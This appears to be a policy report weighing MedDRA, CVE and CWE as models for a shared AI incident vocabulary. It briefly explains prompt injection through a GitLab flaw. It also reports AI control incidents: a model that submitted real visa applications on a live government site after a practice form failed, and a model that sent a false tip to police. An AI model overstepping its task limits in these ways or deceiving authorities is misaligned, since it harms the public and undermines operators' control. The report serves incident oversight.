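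### Who pays for MedDRA and who can change it

Companies pay a subscription that rises with their annual turnover, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers pay nothing. This seems a good model for AI, because the companies that a mandate would cover could easily afford to maintain a vocabulary, and regulators could use it for free.

Any user can request a new term or a change to an existing one. The MSSO's medical officers and an international panel check the request against MedDRA's rules and current medical knowledge. Users can look up every request the MSSO has considered since version 5.1, including those it refused, according to release notes from MSSO (2022). Between the two yearly releases, the MSSO publishes weekly lists of approved changes.

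Six months between releases is still a long wait in an emergency. The 1 March 2020 release had no terms for COVID-19, so the MSSO issued an extra release with 68 COVID-19 terms on 19 April. It also held two webinars, which reached more than 1,100 people. O'Hare and colleagues admit that some national authorities adopted the new terms late, partly because of their own approval procedures.

Not everyone who reports side effects needs to learn MedDRA. For the World Health Organization's vaccine report form, the MSSO helped match a short list of common reactions to MedDRA terms. A nurse could pick from that list, search the full dictionary or type a description. California's public portal for AI incidents could offer a similar short list.

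### A required field

The ICH (2013) guide to electronic case reports makes the MedDRA code for a reaction a required field, so a company can't submit a description without the category. According to O'Hare and colleagues, regulators including those of the US and the EU require MedDRA for adverse event reports. Australia's regulator, the TGA, lists adverse events in its database under MedDRA's preferred terms.

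Under the ICH guide, a coder should also choose the lowest level term closest to what the original reporter described and, if none matches, use clinical judgement to pick the best approximation. A coder who reads "chest pain" should therefore not record it as "heart attack" on a hunch. Someone coding an AI incident could follow the same rule by recording "the agent used a password nobody gave it" before anyone decides whether that was loss of control.

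The longer guidance published with each MedDRA release has had to grow. In 2017 ICH proposed more detailed examples and answers because it recognised that companies were collecting and coding some data poorly (Brennan, 2017, *ICH Working Group to Provide More Detailed Guidance*). Companies used the codes because of the mandate, but 18 years after MedDRA's first release they still needed help choosing the right ones.

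Medical device regulators have a problem closer to AI's, because their reports must describe a fault as well as an injury. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes adverse event codes in separate lists for the device's problem, the component, the investigation and the effect on the patient. If an insulin pump delivers too much insulin, the manufacturer can record the overdelivery in one field and the patient's low blood sugar in another. Regulators in the US and the EU use these codes in their reporting systems. Many lists of AI risks mix causes with harms, and a report form could put them in separate fields.

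### Names for flaws and categories of flaws

Cybersecurity uses two vocabularies run by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw in a product an identifier. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes the kinds of mistake that cause such flaws.

For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. An attacker could use it to read a private entry through prompt injection, inserting instructions into text that a language model will read. GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the record, which lists the affected versions and the flaw's category, CWE-1427, which covers software that fails to neutralise such instructions.

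According to NIST, MITRE and authorised organisations around the world, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign CVE identifiers. Two people who cite CVE-2024-3303 have to mean the same bug, but they can disagree about its cause, its severity and whether to fix it first.

Choosing a CWE category takes more judgement, and people often get it wrong. MITRE set aside 9,468 vulnerability records, 24% of the dataset, for its 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses because their categories might need correcting, according to MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025). Some of those categories were presumably right, since MITRE found them with an imperfect keyword search. There are signs of improvement, as the share of mappings in the top 25 that used categories MITRE discourages fell to about 5% from 10% a year earlier, according to MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025).

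This difference suggests that AI developers and regulators could share incident identifiers long before they agree on categories. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the EU's AI Office could all have cited the same number for the July attack, even if they disagreed about whether it was loss of control. Public databases already number their incidents, but the reporting rules don't require developers to use those numbers.

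CWE has also faced some of the same problems as an AI risk vocabulary and fixed a few of them. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes version 5.0, released in October 2026 with 956 weaknesses. Version 5.0 adds an "overlaps" link, which SKOS doesn't have, for weaknesses that partly coincide. MITRE also renamed its informal "categories" as "groupings" because users kept confusing them with a level of weakness called a "class". The new format would have broken some users' software, so MITRE also released the content in the old format on the same day.

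### The 2025 funding scare

In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its contract to run CVE was about to expire. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme, extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. By then people had started to build alternatives. A CVE board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised system, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own identifiers.

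CISA and MITRE later agreed on a new contract. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) cites sources who say that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the contract to a member of CVE's board. The US government has always been CVE's only funder, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries share the cost. A planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make CVE less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

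Adaptability matters because AI now finds flaws quickly. CVE published more than 67,000 new identifiers between January and mid-September 2026, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. CISA has published a plan to improve the records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, says the plan ignores the most important problem, which is that more and more records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

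Almost everyone in cybersecurity uses CVE, but the expiry of a single contract could still have stopped it. MedDRA's subscription funding looks safer because no single government can end it by missing a deadline. An AI vocabulary that depended on NIST's budget or on volunteers would be at least as vulnerable as CVE was.

### How far CVE and CWE cover AI

CVE covers AI mainly where it resembles ordinary software. Its policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that an individual model usually shouldn't get a CVE identifier, because the real flaws are in the applications and frameworks around it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that its AI working group also found that most problems arise in applications. The GitLab flaw fits this description, but a hiring model that rejects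 women doesn't, although the harm may be greater.

Even security specialists disagree about where the limit is. The working group's survey on AI-related vulnerabilities produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to board minutes from the CVE Program (2025).

In April 2026, CWE had only four categories specific to AI, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which states that attacks on AI are still difficult to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them. Version 5.0 added stages of AI development, so an entry can now record when a weakness enters a system.

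New categories can also take a long time. A contributor submitted material on prompt injection in March 2023 (entry history, MITRE, 2024), and MITRE published the category in November 2024 (*CWE-1427 Detail*, MITRE, 2024). That took 20 months, compared with seven weeks for MedDRA's COVID-19 terms. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pandemic drew more urgent attention and prompt injection was harder to define than a viral infection. But many new AI risks will be more like prompt injection in both respects.

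Frontier developers may soon use both vocabularies regularly. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI companies could assign identifiers to flaws they find in other organisations' software. They would have to check for duplicates, have people validate each finding and give it a CWE category. This shows that AI companies can be required to cite a shared category, although the trial covers flaws that AI finds rather than harms that AI causes.

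### Whether AI meets the same conditions

| Condition | MedDRA | CVE and CWE | AI risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Regulators require a code | Rules bind the organisations that assign identifiers | Californian and EU report forms require no shared category |
| Funded maintainer | Company subscriptions | A US government contract for CVE | Mostly researchers and volunteers |
| Fast changes | Twice a year, or within weeks in an emergency | Days for an identifier, 20 months for prompt injection | Irregular releases |
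| Training | Webinars and guidance with each release | Guidance and working groups | Each project instructs its own coders |
| Cost of not using it | The report doesn't meet the required format | Customers' security tools may miss the flaw | Almost none |

Funding could provide a maintainer, faster changes and training fairly quickly. The other two conditions are harder to meet because somebody has to give developers a reason to use the vocabulary.

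Regulators supplied that reason for MedDRA. For CVE, it came from customers, because security tools around the world look up its identifiers and a vendor that doesn't use them makes work harder for its customers. AI developers don't yet have many customers whose software looks up risk categories. VAIR's builders found no regulator or leading developer using it, as one would expect without a mandate or customer demand. A mandate seems the more likely route for AI, and it could also lead to good guidance and quick corrections, because companies that had to use the codes would want both.

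### What governments could use in 2026

The most promising route to adoption is California's power under SB 53 to accept an equivalent federal reporting standard. The law allows this standard to be a guidance document, and a developer that chose to follow it would break California law by failing to meet it. Voluntary federal guidance that included a shared vocabulary could therefore become binding, at least on developers that opted in.

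This power seems to have produced nothing yet, partly because the federal government is still working on its own reporting process. If California does use the power, other states could copy its choices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois, and that California still has to decide how to triage information about incidents. Shared categories would help with that triage.

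In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. By early November, no reporting form had been published.

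Voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, also issued in October, are more useful for a vocabulary because they define a "super intelligence control incident". This occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the controls that its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker's instructions, as in prompt injection. A separate definition covers near misses, and the agencies have set up channels for sharing information about both.

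Hoefer applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site, so this looks like a control incident. California's rule, which concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, would probably not cover it.

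The new definition would make a good SKOS concept, because it specifies what to include, what to exclude and how the concept differs from a cybersecurity incident. People will still disagree about which actions are "significant". OpenAI, the EU and California also already give "loss of control" other meanings, so someone would need to map the new definition to each of them.

Following one of Europe's harmonised standards will count as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a standard that required particular risk categories would give companies a good reason to adopt them. But Dhiman's 2026 comparison treated these standards as still to come, and they mainly concern high-risk systems rather than the risks that frontier developers track.

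Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories have only promised to share alerts so far, but companies that exchange them will soon notice if they use the same words differently.

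### Why AI may be harder

MedDRA and CVE seem a better guide to classifying AI control incidents than to classifying discrimination or manipulation. Nausea means much the same today as it did in 1999, and a second engineer can usually reproduce a software flaw. Control incidents are closer to software flaws than many other AI harms are, since an investigator can often see in the logs which restriction an agent bypassed. Many AI harms are less clearly defined. For example, whether a hiring system discriminated can depend on which definition of fairness people use, and they can't settle that by checking the logs.

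Developers may also prefer vague categories. "Unintended action" sounds milder than "control incident", and a precise category could show that a company had a duty to report. Hoefer points out that regulators and plaintiffs can use a candid report to establish what a company knew and when.

Drug companies have the same temptation, but doctors and patients can report side effects too, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's version. Outsiders often know much less about an AI model in testing. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and the police learned of it in early October.

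CVE's pilot partly addresses the problem of software suppliers failing to act when a flaw needs an identifier. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority and nobody assigns an identifier within 72 hours of the AI company contacting the supplier, the AI company can assign one itself. A regulator or a public database could similarly number AI incidents when the developer doesn't, but only if somebody outside the company finds out about them.
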